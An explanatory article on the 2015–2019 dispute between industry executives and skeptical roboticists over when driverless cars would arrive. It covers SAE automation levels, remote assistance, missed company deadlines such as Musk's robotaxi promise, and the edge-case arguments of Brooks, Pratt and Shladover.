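# Self-driving car forecasts: industry optimists, skeptical roboticists, and what the outcome says about AI predictions

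## What counts as a driverless car, and who disagreed about when it would come

A self-driving car has a computer system that uses cameras and other sensors to steer, brake and watch the road in place of a human driver. The form most available to the public today is the robotaxi, a taxi with no human driver on board. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the American market. In February 2026 it had 3,000 cars and gave more than 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

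These services arrived after a long public argument. Between 2015 and 2019, the heads of car and technology companies promised driverless fleets within a few years, while some prominent roboticists replied that they would take much longer. The companies missed their dates and many projects closed, but driverless cars eventually began operating in some cities and under some conditions. Whether the companies or the roboticists were more accurate depends on what each had forecast, which is hard to establish from the vocabulary used at the time.

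Part of the trouble is that people use "self-driving" to mean different things. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard California's regulations rely on, does not use the word for this reason. It notes that some people mean a car with no driver present, others a car whose occupant is not driving, and others a car in which a system does any part of the driving. Under the loosest of these meanings, a car with cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead counts as self-driving.

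### The levels of driving automation

The SAE standard replaces the word "driverless" with six levels, from 0 (the human does all the driving) to 5. A car's level depends on which parts of the driving the human and the system each do, and on whether the system works only under certain conditions. Three of the levels matter most for the forecasts.

| | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
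| Who steers, accelerates and brakes | The system | The system | The system |
| Who watches the road and makes sure the car reacts | The human driver | The system | The system |
| Who copes when something fails | The human driver | The system | The system |
| Where it works | Within stated limits | Within stated limits | Wherever a typically skilled human could drive |

Level 3 lies in between and plays little part in this dispute. At this level the car drives, but a person must stay ready to take over when the car alerts them.

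A drive from an apartment in San Francisco to a cabin in the mountains on a January evening can include roadworks in the city, a long stretch of freeway and snow at the end.

At Level 2 the traveler sits behind the wheel for the whole trip. On the freeway the system keeps the car in its lane and controls its distance from the car in front, as Tesla's Autopilot did when the forecasts began, but she has to watch the road and correct the system's mistakes. If she neglects this and looks at her phone, she is still the driver under SAE's definitions.

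At Level 4, a passenger can hail a robotaxi and fall asleep in the back. The car can drive through roadworks, and if one of its computers fails, it switches to a spare and pulls over without her help. But the service covers only the city and its surroundings, so she can't book a ride all the way to a cabin outside that area and has to finish the journey some other way.

At Level 5, the car takes her to the cabin door. It isn't restricted to approved roads or clear weather. It may still pull over and wait in a white-out, since the standard requires only what a typically skilled driver could manage. At the start of 2026, no company was claiming to have reached Level 5, according to the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*.

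A private car, as well as a taxi, can be Level 4. It could drive itself on the freeway while its owner sleeps, ask her to take the wheel at the exit, and park safely if she doesn't wake up. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* says that on such a trip she would need to drive if prompted "in order to reach your destination", whereas at Level 3 she would need to do so to stay safe.

### The operating domain

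Level 4 differs from Level 5 in its operating domain, the set of places, roads, hours and weather in which a Level 4 car may drive (SAE calls this the "operational design domain"). Level 4 systems can differ enormously in difficulty. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on closed tracks have met the definition for decades, because barriers keep everything unexpected out of their way. A robotaxi in downtown San Francisco is also Level 4 but has a far harder job. A forecast of "Level 4 by 2021" is therefore vague unless the forecaster specifies where, at what hours and in what weather the car will drive.

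The manufacturer sets the limits of a car's domain, sometimes for commercial as well as technical reasons, and a regulator can tighten them. Under rules that California adopted on April 28, 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict a company's service area, road types, weather conditions or hours without revoking its permit, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In November 2026, Waymo took its cars off freeways across the United States after a California ban, according to AFP's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026). The cars remained Level 4 during the restriction, which Waymo called temporary.

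### Safety drivers

Most cars that companies call driverless began with a safety driver, an employee in the car who watches the system and can take control. SAE International classifies a prototype intended for Level 4 as Level 4, not Level 2, even while an employee supervises every mile. This is because a level records what the manufacturer designed the system to do, which no outside test can determine. That is reasonable for engineers classifying a design, but it can mislead anyone scoring a forecast, because a company can truthfully announce Level 4 cars on public roads years before it trusts one of them to drive without a safety driver.

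California's permits are a better measure because they are based on what the state allows a company to do. One permit covers tests with a safety driver, another covers tests without one, and a company needs a third, for deployment, before it can charge passengers. By the California Assembly Transportation Committee's count, 36 companies held the first permit in June 2026 and only six had received the second. Under the new rules, an ordinary car must cover 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before the state will consider it for either of the other two permits.

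Some robotaxis have no place for a safety driver. US regulators have cleared Amazon-owned Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles without steering wheels over two years (Funk, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels and losing the brake*).

### Remote assistance and remote driving

Robotaxi companies that take the employee out of the car still keep staff in offices who can help a car that gets stuck. Whether the car counts as driverless depends on what kind of help they give.

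In remote assistance, a person elsewhere answers a car's question or suggests a path, while the car keeps doing the driving. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with an odd arrangement of cones. The car sends a query, an employee looks at the live camera feeds and confirms which lane the cones close, and the software then plans how to proceed. On a narrow street blocked by a truck, the employee may propose a route across a private driveway, which the cars normally avoid. According to Waymo, the software evaluates the suggestion and may reject it.

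In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers and brakes the car in real time. SAE International states that this is not automation, because the car still has a driver. In its example, a campus delivery vehicle breaks down and parks itself, and an employee then steers it back to the depot over a wireless link. The regulations in California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* make the same distinction in law, defining "remote assistant" and "remote driver" separately.

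Waymo says that its service does not rely on remote drivers, that its remote staff do not watch the cars continuously, and that the car is always "in charge" of the driving. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman objects that being in charge of a task does not mean performing all of it. One of SAE's own examples partly supports him. A car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote employee sees that it is an empty bag and tells the car to continue. SAE classifies this as assistance, but a human recognized the object, and SAE's own definition of driving includes recognizing objects on the road.

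Brooks goes further and argues that a service that needs remote help falls short of Level 4, even if it looks like Level 4 to a bystander. He is wrong on the wording of the standard, since both of its examples of remote assistance involve Level 4 cars. His argument about cost is stronger. The business case for a robotaxi depends on not paying a driver, and each call for help adds back some of that labor cost. The amount is hard for outsiders to estimate because none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's inquiry disclosed how often their staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

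### Four claims inside one forecast

Even with the levels settled, a sentence such as "self-driving cars are coming" can contain four separate claims:

- The technology will work at all.
- It will work by a certain date.
- It will spread to a certain scale, such as fifty cities or a tenth of all journeys.
- It will pay, meaning that fares will cover the cars, the staff and the cost of development.

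A forecast can be right about one milestone and wrong about the next. A company may run a few excellent driverless cars in one suburb and never be able to afford to expand to a second, or fill several cities with cars that lose money on every ride. Brooks similarly argues that research ideas, large deployments and changes to the wider economy move at different speeds, and that people go wrong when they assume one speed for all of them.

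Suppose an executive had said in 2016, "By the end of 2025, you will get around town in a self-driving car." This came true for residents of San Francisco, one of five metropolitan areas where anyone with Waymo's app could order a car with nobody at the wheel. It was false for residents of Boston, which had no such service. If "a self-driving car" meant one's own car, as most people understood the phrase at the time, the forecast was false everywhere. Brooks recalls that people originally pictured a family car that needed no driver, and that the taxi took its place later. On his strict reading, which allows no remote help, the forecast was false even in San Francisco. It also didn't mention money, so Waymo's financial results have no bearing on whether it came true.

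Real forecasts caused the same confusion. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project and later co-founded the driverless-vehicle company Aurora, said in 2019 that small deployments would come within five years and that the cars would then "phase in over the next 30 to 50 years". In the essay *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks cited the longer figure as proof that even a leading builder of the technology thought Level 5 was decades off. A reader replied with other remarks in which Urmson expected tens of thousands of vehicles on the road within five years, and took these to be Level 4 cars without safety drivers. Urmson had forecast both when the first cars would arrive and how long they would take to spread, and Brooks and the reader each quoted the forecast that supported their own view.

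A forecaster can avoid this by fixing the test in advance. In the same 2019 essay, Brooks set three conditions for counting a car as a driverless taxi: it has no safety driver on board, members of the public choose the destination and pay, and it drives on ordinary streets shared with human drivers. His list of predictions from January 2018 had likewise given separate dates for a first restricted taxi service, for service in ten cities and for service in fifty. Most of those entries were no-earlier-than forecasts, which are wrong only if the event happens before the given year. A company's promise to deliver by a given year is wrong if the event comes late, so the two kinds of forecast need different scoring.

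### The two camps

Among the optimists, Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, made the boldest promises and repeated them most often. Many were about cars that Tesla was selling to private owners. Mark Fields, who ran Ford until 2017, committed the company to a driverless ride-hailing fleet. Kyle Vogt co-founded Cruise, which General Motors bought and built up as its robotaxi company. Urmson was also an optimist early on and hoped his son would never need a driver's license, but by 2019 he had become much more guarded.

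Brooks was the most persistent skeptic. He entered artificial intelligence as a graduate student in 1976, built humanoid robots at MIT and later sold thousands of factory robots through his company Rethink Robotics. In 1987 he heard the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns announce that a vehicle had driven itself on an autobahn at 90 kilometers an hour, and he has called progress since then "breathtaking". Steven Shladover, a research engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, had studied automated roads for decades before the boom began. Gill Pratt, a former MIT professor who headed Toyota's research institute, said at the start of 2017 that no company was close to Level 5.

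The labels "industry optimists" and "skeptical roboticists" fit only loosely, because several of the optimists were roboticists who had competed in races run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. No vehicle finished the first race, across the Mojave Desert in 2004. A Stanford team under Sebastian Thrun won the second in 2005, and a Carnegie Mellon team with Urmson as its technical director won the third, through a mock city, in 2007. Thrun and Urmson both went on to lead Google's project, so the optimism there came from people with direct experience of building driverless cars and seeing them fail.

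Pratt worked for one of the world's largest car makers. People could also be optimistic about AI in general without believing a particular date for driverless cars. In 2019, Brooks predicted that Tesla would have no driverless taxis by the end of 2020. Kai-Fu Lee, a large investor in Chinese AI companies and a great enthusiast for the technology, agreed with him and offered to eat the million robotaxis that others expected if they appeared.

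The disagreement was also narrower than the labels "optimist" and "skeptic" suggest. Brooks wrote in 2019 that he was enthusiastic about driverless cars in the long term, so he and the companies disagreed only about when the technology would work and how widely. Pratt and Urmson could both be right, because Pratt was speaking of Level 5 while Urmson's near-term plans were for small deployments.

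## What the companies promised between 2015 and 2019

By 2015, technology companies had been forecasting driverless cars for several years, and the cars always seemed about five years away. MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* made this point in 2016. In 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin promised the cars within five years. Musk made a similar forecast in 2014, and Google gave itself another five years in 2015. The magazine took the newer forecasts more seriously because large car makers were now making them too.

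The table lists the best-known promises of the next few years and what existed when each one came due.

| Who and when | What they promised | Due | What existed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, Google, March 2015 | His 11-year-old son would not need a driver's license | Late 2019 | A small Waymo service near Phoenix, mostly with safety drivers |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | End of 2017 | Level 2 driver assistance |
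| Mark Fields, Ford, August 2016 | Ride-hailing cars without steering wheels or pedals | 2021 | Test cars with safety drivers |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars providing most Lyft rides | 2021 | Human drivers on almost all rides |
| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla driving itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | No such drive |
| General Motors, early 2017 (press report) | Thousands of self-driving cars in service with Lyft | 2018 | Test cars with safety drivers |
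| Musk, April 2017 | Owners sleeping safely in a moving Tesla | About April 2019 | Level 2 driver assistance |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | 2022 | A fleet in the hundreds |
| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | None |

### What each promise covered

"I think we will have complete autonomy in approximately two years," Musk said in an interview reported in Korosec's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (2015). He added that the car had to be less likely than a person to have an accident. He said regulators would then need about another year to approve it, and five or more in some places. Musk called his target "level 4", but the article explains the levels using an older government scale on which 4 was the top. He wanted software that worked on millions of roads in winter, summer, rain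 and dust, which is closer to what SAE now calls Level 5.

In October 2016 Musk announced that every new Tesla had the hardware for Level 5. He said that by the end of 2017 one would drive from Los Angeles to Times Square "without the need for a single touch, including the charger", according to Brown's *Hands at 10 and 2* (2021). Fehrenbacher (2016) reported that Musk warned on the same call that it would take time to validate the software and win regulators' approval. Early in 2018 he moved the drive to the first half of that year, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Tesla to Launch Cross-Country Road Trip in Self Driving Car*. The drive is the easiest of his promises to judge, because it was a single trip and someone could have sat behind the wheel throughout. It was delayed because the software wasn't ready, and regulators had little to do with it.

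A private team completed the route in January 2026, about eight years late. Hurd (2026), in *A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York*, reports that their car covered 3,081 miles in just over 58 hours, partly through snow. The only interruption came when the owner accidentally touched the wheel. The car was a 2024 Model S with a newer computer than the 2016 models had, so the trip doesn't support Musk's claim about the hardware.

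In a 2017 TED interview, the host asked Elon Musk when, regulation aside, an owner could safely fall asleep in the car. Musk said about two years (Bronner, 2017, *Watch and Read the Transcript of Elon Musk's 'Boring' TED Talk*). In September 2026, the software Tesla sold to car owners was still Level 2.

Musk made his most famous forecast, of a million robotaxis, at Autonomy Day, a Tesla event for investors in April 2019. *Tesla Autonomy Day* (Dennin, 2019) quotes his timetable. Tesla would finish all the software's features by the end of 2019. By the second quarter of 2020 it would be confident that nobody in the car needed to watch the road, and by the end of that year some regulators would agree. Most of the robotaxis would be customers' own cars, turned into taxis by new software. Musk said approval would not come everywhere, so a few permissive states would have satisfied that part of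 the forecast. But the software did not become reliable enough in time. Tesla had no autonomous taxis at the end of 2020, as Brooks noted in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (2022).

Urmson's pledge was looser than later accounts suggest. In *How a driverless car sees the road*, he first said that a release date was "hard to say because it's a really complicated problem". He then mentioned that his elder son would be old enough to drive in four and a half years, and said, "My team and I are committed to making sure that doesn't happen." He was setting a goal with a deadline, not estimating when the work would be done. The news site MyJoyOnline nevertheless reported that he aimed to make the technology standard on the roads within five years.

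Ford's promise was narrower than Musk's. Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts*, a collection of such statements from news reports, records that Fields intended the 2021 cars only for ride-hailing fleets and expected private sales to start several years later. Ford later added that the cars would work in a predefined area, which makes them Level 4, but it still missed the date. Zimmer, Lyft's co-founder, expected private car ownership to all but end in major US cities by 2025.

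The General Motors plan is less certain because it comes from a rumor. According to the research firm Emerj, Reuters reported the rumor in early 2017. That year, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, wrote only that the company expected to be the first high-volume manufacturer to build fully autonomous cars in a mass-production plant.

In March 2018 Waymo said it would buy up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, which could serve a million trips a day. Two months later it announced a deal for up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans. According to Brooks, by May 2025 it had 1,500 Jaguars and was preparing to equip 2,000 more, after which it planned to switch to another model. In February 2026 Waymo was giving 400,000 rides a week, or about 57,000 a day, which is about 6 percent of the million-trip capacity it had suggested for 2022.

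### Brooks's list of twenty predictions

In 2017 Brooks copied a list of executives' predictions from the Driverless Future site, and he has reprinted it in his yearly scorecards. In January 2026 he wrote that 18 of the 20 predictions had come due and that "NONE" had come true, but in 2022 he had counted 23 predictions, 17 of them due by 2021. The 2022 count matches the entries on Driverless Future, excluding three from people outside the industry, and on that count 22 were due by the end of 2025.

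Many of the entries failed on any reading:

- The startup nuTonomy planned to run taxis in Singapore by 2018 and in ten cities by 2020.
- The suppliers Delphi and Mobileye promised a Level 4 system that car makers could buy off the shelf in 2019.
- An Audi executive said that the next A8 sedan would drive itself "with full autonomy" in 2017.
- Nissan intended to sell consumers a car that could handle city traffic on its own by 2020.

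BMW did launch the electric car it had promised for 2021, but the driver still has to watch the road.

Other predictions were vague enough to have arguably come true. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in October 2017 that fully autonomous cars would be on the road within four years. In October 2020 Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. Huang's prediction came true if a small fleet in one area counts, but not if "fully autonomous" means Level 5. Justin Rattner of Intel predicted in 2012 that driverless cars would be available within ten years, and by 2022 people in Phoenix could hail one. The GM entry on the list is an executive's remark that most of the industry expected self-driving cars on the road by 2020, rather than a promise by the company.

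Toyota used "autonomous" to mean cars that could join and leave a highway and change lanes without input from the driver, according to Quartz's *A timeline of when self-driving cars will be on the road*. The company began selling a system of roughly this kind in Japan in 2021, a year late, although the driver has to supervise it.

Brooks's "none" is therefore true of Huang's and Rattner's forecasts only on his strict reading, which rules out remote help. But no company on the list that promised to build a driverless car delivered it by its own date.

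### Why the optimists expected success

The forecasts followed a real advance in computer vision. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet contest, in which programs name the objects in photographs, with an error rate of about 15 percent against 26 percent for the runner-up. By 2015 the best networks were below 4 percent. Even Brooks writes that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, "unexpectedly crushed" many rival approaches after thirty years of slow progress. A car has to recognize pedestrians, signs and other vehicles before it can respond to them, so the advance removed a large obstacle. Musk thought it was the main obstacle, and said in the interview that Bronner transcribed, "Once you solve cameras or vision, then autonomy is solved."

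The cars also impressed their riders. Urmson described a 2013 trial in which Google lent cars to 100 employees from outside the project, who had to keep watching the road. All of them said they loved the cars, including a Porsche driver who had first called the idea stupid. One of Google's cars in Mountain View came upon a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck in circles on the road. Nobody had prepared the software for this, but the car slowed down and drove on safely. The incident is good evidence for the optimists because it suggests that a cautious car can cope with some edge cases without recognizing exactly what is happening.

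The companies expected data to fix the remaining errors. Google pooled its cars' observations of hundreds of thousands of pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles to predict how each kind would move. It also simulated three million miles of driving a day. Tesla could collect data from its customers' cars. Musk described to Korosec a "shadow mode", in which the software works out what it would do while a human drives, so that engineers can compare its choices with what happened without risk to anyone.

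Google and Tesla disagreed about which sensors to use and how to develop a driverless car. Google's project, which became Waymo, used detailed maps and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Urmson showed a night scene at an intersection where the lidar detected a cyclist before he was visible in the camera image. The cyclist ran a red light, and Google's car waited for him, while the human drivers beside it had already started to pull forward.

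Musk called lidar a "fool's errand", Dennin reported. He argued that cameras should be enough because road systems are designed for human eyes, and that a car using them could probably drive ten times better than a person. Cameras were also cheap enough to put in every car Tesla sold, which gave the company far more driving data than a test fleet could collect. If Tesla's approach worked, it would work on nearly every road at once. Waymo had to map each new area and equip expensive cars, but it could remove the safety driver in one suburb before its cars could drive in the rest of the country.

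Urmson also doubted that a company could reach driverless cars by gradually improving driver assistance, as Tesla was trying to do. In the 2013 trial, one employee turned around while the car was going 65 miles an hour to get a laptop and a charging cable out of his bag because his phone was running low. Urmson concluded that drivers pay less attention as the system gets better, so selling a half-finished system to the public would be dangerous.

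### From a good demonstration to a date

Musk knew that a demonstration is much easier than a product. In the interview in which he promised complete autonomy in two years, he told Korosec, "Demoware is easy; production software is hard." He had recently turned down a bet with George Hotz, a hacker who had built a self-driving car in his garage. Hotz wanted to show that his system could keep a car in its lane from Los Angeles to San Diego. Musk suspected that Hotz could make it work on that one road, but not on roads everywhere.

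Urmson said that American drivers make a mistake that leads to an accident about once every 100,000 miles, while a self-driving system makes about 1,000 decisions per mile. To match those drivers, the system can make no more than one accident-causing mistake in 100 million decisions.

No demonstration can measure errors that rare. A statistical rule of thumb is that if nothing goes wrong in *n* miles, one can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n* per mile. A perfect 3,000-mile drive from Los Angeles to New York would therefore show only that the car fails less than once every 1,000 miles. To show that it has accidents no more often than Urmson's drivers, the company would need 300,000 miles without one. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so a similar test for deaths would take somewhat under 300 million miles. Both figures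 assume that the test roads resemble the ones customers use and that the software stays the same during the test, but in practice engineers change it constantly.

To forecast a date, a company needs to know both its failure rate and how fast that rate is falling. In 2019 Brooks cited a report that Uber wanted its safety drivers to intervene only once every 13 miles and was far from achieving it. Going from 13 miles to 100,000 takes about thirteen doublings, which is six and a half years if the distance doubles every six months and thirteen if it doubles every year. The comparison overstates the gap, since many interventions would not have prevented an accident. But the date still depends heavily on the pace of improvement, which may slow once engineers have fixed the most common faults.

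To justify a date, a company would have needed several years of failure counts, based on one definition of failure, from ordinary roads not chosen for being easy. It would also have needed some reason to think it could fix rare faults as quickly as it had fixed common ones. Musk did not claim to have this evidence in 2015. He told Korosec, "The data is not yet there to support a fully autonomous vehicle," and he expected shadow mode to supply that data.

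According to Dennin, Tesla estimated in July 2016 that worldwide regulatory approval would take about 6 billion miles of driving, and that its cars were covering 3 million miles a day. At that rate, they would need 2,000 days, until the beginning of 2022. The fleet was growing, so Tesla could expect to reach 6 billion miles sooner, but approval before 2020 would have depended heavily on that growth.

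Musk had also suggested a way to tell whether AI was speeding up. At a Stanford event in October 2015, he proposed watching whether one's predictions move closer or further away each year, as Electrek (2015) reported. His own predictions for full autonomy moved closer at first, from five or six years away in October 2014 to about three in October 2015 and two that December. But in April 2017 he still put a car its owner could sleep in two years away, and in December 2017 he said that self-driving would be safer than a human driver in three years. By his own measure progress had slowed, yet in November 2018 he expected full self-driving the following year.

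### Investment, share prices and recruitment

Companies also had financial reasons to announce early dates, since seeming close to a driverless car could bring in large sums. GM paid $581 million for Cruise in 2016 and, according to Emerj, $500 million for a stake of about 9 percent in Lyft. Tesla had an additional reason, because it was selling customers self-driving software that could not yet drive the car by itself. Brooks argues that many buyers paid for the software because they expected their cars to soon earn money as taxis. At Autonomy Day, Tesla estimated that each car could make a gross profit of $30,000 a year. When asked where some of the figures came from, Musk said, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there," according to The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019).

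The evidence on whether forecasts of autonomy raised share prices is mixed. Tesla's shares rose in November 2015 around an earnings call on which Musk predicted that all cars would eventually be autonomous, although the company had just reported its largest loss in ten quarters (Snyder, 2015). The call covered other business too, so the forecast may have had little to do with the rise. Autonomy Day came two days before another earnings report, when doubts about Tesla's production targets and losses were growing, according to *3 Takeaways From Tesla's Autonomy Day Event* (Reisinger, 2019). The event apparently did not lift the share price, since the headline in The Truth About Cars says the stock sank.

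Ambitious dates may also have helped companies hire. A few weeks before his December 2015 forecast, Musk advertised on Twitter for "hardcore software engineers" to work on Autopilot and called the project a "super high priority", according to the blog post *Elon Musk Says Level 4 System Ready In 2 Years* (2015) by Alt Energy Autos. The timing suggests a link, but there is no sign that he chose the date to attract applicants.

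These incentives don't show that the executives disbelieved what they said. Tesla began designing its own self-driving chip in about 2015, which would have been an expensive project for a company that thought the goal was far off. Some executives with similar incentives gave much later dates. Travis Kalanick of Uber, for example, expected a driverless fleet by 2030. Urmson became more cautious in public while running a startup that depended on investors. In 2024 a US judge dismissed a lawsuit by Tesla shareholders who accused Musk of misleading them about the timeline, and accepted the company's argument that his statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism. That ruling was about legal liability and didn't settle what Musk believed. Incentives can also produce early dates without dishonesty, if investors prefer to fund the people who are already the most optimistic and reporters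 prefer to quote them.

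## Why some roboticists expected a long delay

The skeptical roboticists accepted that computers could already handle most driving. They expected a long delay because the rest was much harder, and a company has to deal with nearly all of it before it can remove the safety driver. Some also pointed to obstacles outside the car, including pedestrians' habits, the public's reaction to crashes and the roads.

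### Pratt and Shladover on full automation

At the CES electronics show in January 2016, Pratt called for "trillion-mile reliability". Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2016 CES* (2016) gives his reasoning. Toyota sells about 10 million vehicles a year, and each lasts about 10 years and travels 10,000 miles a year, so roughly 100 million Toyotas are on the road, driving a trillion miles a year. Developers had so far measured reliability over millions of miles, most of them easy. If even one mile in a thousand is hard, Toyotas drive a billion hard miles every year.

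This target was far stricter than the standard human drivers meet. At the American death rate, a trillion miles of human driving leads to about 11,000 deaths. Pratt justified the higher standard by saying society tolerates human error but expects machines to be nearly perfect. A year later he asked whether Americans would accept a machine twice as safe as a person if 17,500 people a year still died. He didn't answer, but said people had historically shown almost no tolerance for deaths caused by flaws in a machine. If the public would settle for cars that match human drivers, a company could be ready much sooner.

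In the same speech, transcribed in Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (2017), Pratt said that nobody was close to Level 5. He said it would take many years of machine learning and far more testing than anyone had done. But he thought several manufacturers would probably have Level 4 cars running in specific places within a decade, and that ride services might be the best way to bring them to market.

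Shladover gave the latest date. In *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like*, published in Scientific American in June 2016, he wrote that cars able to drive in every situation (Level 5) would not arrive until 2075. They might come sooner, he added, "but not by much". He had previously said that Level 5 would not be feasible until after 2040, but people quoted him as saying it would arrive in 2040. He offered no calculation for either year, so his reasons deserve more weight than the dates.

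His main reason was software. In the United States, a fatal crash happened about once in every 3.3 million hours of driving, so a self-driving car would have to run day and night for more than 370 years without one to match that record. An ordinary laptop freezes far more often, and in traffic a delay of a tenth of a second can be dangerous. Engineers could prove mathematically that some very simple programs were free of faults, but they had no such method for anything as complex as a driving system. Checking software already accounted for half the cost of a new aircraft, according to Shladover, even though an autopilot has an easier job. It rarely deals with more than one or two other aircraft and has tens of seconds to react, whereas a car must track dozens of objects and react within fractions of a second.

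Shladover also doubted that machine learning would help, because two identical cars would learn from different traffic and behave differently after a year. A company can avoid this problem by pooling the data, as Google did, and installing the same software in every car. His point about proof is harder to answer, although it depends on people demanding something close to proof before they let the cars drive.

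He was much more hopeful about Level 4, which he expected within ten years in parking garages closed to pedestrians, on low-speed campus shuttles and in lanes reserved for trucks and buses. He thought the most common use would be private cars driving themselves on mapped stretches of freeway in fair weather. He did not list taxis on ordinary city streets.

### Edge cases

An edge case is a rare situation that a system was not built or trained to handle well. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* explains the problem in terms of training data. A system trained only on sunny days may handle rain badly, because rain changes what its cameras record. Engineers can add rainy days to the data, but they can't collect examples of situations nobody has thought of.

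In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* (June 2017), Brooks took his examples from his neighborhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where parked cars line both sides of narrow one-way streets. One morning he reached the end of his block and found that roadworks had closed the only street he could legally turn into. His only legal option was to stay where he was, but he drove the wrong way down a one-way street instead. He also asked how a police officer would direct a car with nobody in it, how a tow-truck operator would know the car wasn't about to drive off, and how the car would exchange insurance details after a minor crash.

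A self-driving car has a lot to work out when, for example, a delivery truck is double-parked in its lane on a two-way street and a worker standing behind the truck waves an arm.

The car has to tell whether the truck is parked or waiting in a line of traffic, using small clues such as flashing hazard lights, an open rear door, or an empty driver's seat. It also has to recognize the worker's movement as a gesture and notice that the truck is blocking its view of part of the oncoming lane.

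It then has to predict what will happen. The worker may step sideways, or somebody may walk out from in front of the truck. If passing the truck means driving 80 feet in the oncoming lane at 10 miles an hour, the self-driving car will be in that lane for about five and a half seconds. An oncoming car at 25 miles an hour travels 200 feet in that time, so the self-driving car needs to see about 280 feet of clear road before it pulls out.

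Finally, the car has to decide whether to wait, creep out for a better view, pass, turn off or ask for remote assistance. The wave could mean "come around" or "stay back", or the worker could be greeting a friend. Brooks points out that the best choice also depends on the kind of truck. A garbage truck will stop again every few yards, so a driver behind it should take the next side street. A delivery truck probably won't stop again soon, so it makes sense to wait and follow it. A plumber may move if someone honks. Waiting too long blocks the street, and passing at the wrong moment can cause a head-on crash.

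A car can have an excellent average safety record and still drive badly on hard miles. Ackerman, in *Toyota's Gill Pratt on Self-Driving Cars and the Reality of Full Autonomy*, quotes Pratt as saying that "not all miles are the same". Suppose, as an invented example, that 99 miles in 100 are easy, and that a car makes a serious mistake once in a million easy miles and once in 1,000 hard ones. Its average is one serious mistake in about 91,000 miles. If engineers make it ten times better on the easy miles, the average improves only to one in 99,000. If the company then moves the car, with the same software, to a district where ten miles in 100 are hard, it makes a serious mistake about every 10,000 miles. The average is therefore little use for predicting how the car will do in a new place unless the mix of easy and hard miles is similar.

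Cars that run the same software also make the same mistakes. A confused human driver at Brooks's closed junction holds up one street for a few minutes, but if a company's software can't handle the closure, every empty car the company sends there gets stuck. Brooks imagined "hordes" of them piling up.

Brad Templeton, a writer on driverless cars who was working with the delivery-robot company Starship, replied in the comments on the essay. He said Brooks had made the common error of assuming that a problem that looked hard after brief thought would take decades to solve. The same reasoning fifteen years earlier, he argued, would have ruled out the cars already on the road. He said Waymo had driven 4 million kilometers, and the developers had already met or imagined every situation on Brooks's list. They could put each one into a simulator, generate a thousand variations and test every new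 version of the software on all of them. Problems would never disappear entirely, but a company could start a service once they were rare enough. In the meantime, the cars could avoid difficult streets and call a control center when they got stuck.

Brooks answered that he talked every week with people building these simulators, and they agreed that the rare cases would take a long time to work through. He said that if the cars avoided difficult streets, they would avoid his whole neighborhood, perhaps for thirty years. He accepted that remote staff would be part of the solution, and described hospital robots that already called an operations center when they were in trouble. He wrote that he was "having trouble figuring out what we are disagreeing on". Both men expected engineers to solve the problems, but Templeton was thinking about when a service could start on easier streets, while Brooks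 was thinking about when the cars would work everywhere.

An edge case also matters less when the car can resolve it by slowing down or stopping. Google's car dealt safely with the woman chasing a duck because it could slow down until she had moved. Stopping at the closed junction is also safe, but a car that only stops there never reaches its destination. Caution can therefore prevent many crashes without making a useful taxi, so a taxi company also needs a way to get stuck cars moving, such as remote assistance.

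Pratt was wary of remote drivers. He told Ackerman that they would depend on a working internet connection and protection from hackers, and that people are bad at suddenly taking over in an emergency. This is a strong objection to remote driving at speed, but a weaker one to remote assistance for a car that has already stopped, because a remote employee has time to understand the scene.

### How cars and pedestrians read each other

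In a January 2017 essay, *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*, Brooks argued that city driving is partly a social activity. Before stepping off the curb near his home, people look for a sign that the driver has seen them. When snow covers the sidewalk, they walk in the road and expect drivers to give them room. In nearby Central Square, a steady stream of pedestrians can trap a car on a side street until someone takes pity and waves the driver through.

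Pedestrians can't make eye contact with the driver of a driverless car. Brooks thought the car would therefore have to be extremely cautious, and that people would take advantage of this. Someone could pretend to step off the curb just to make it stop, which few would try with a human driver who might get angry. He expected the car to delay everyone behind it and residents to come to despise it. He reported that one manufacturer was already so worried about people bullying its test cars that it made them look like ordinary models.

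He also expected owners to behave badly. A person could send a car around the block while shopping, or have it hold a parking space all day before an evening event. He predicted that the resulting public anger, which might be "fierce", would keep Level 4 cars to restricted areas even after the technology was good enough. He thought ride services might be possible in parts of large cities where pedestrians mostly obey the walk signals, such as some areas of San Francisco.

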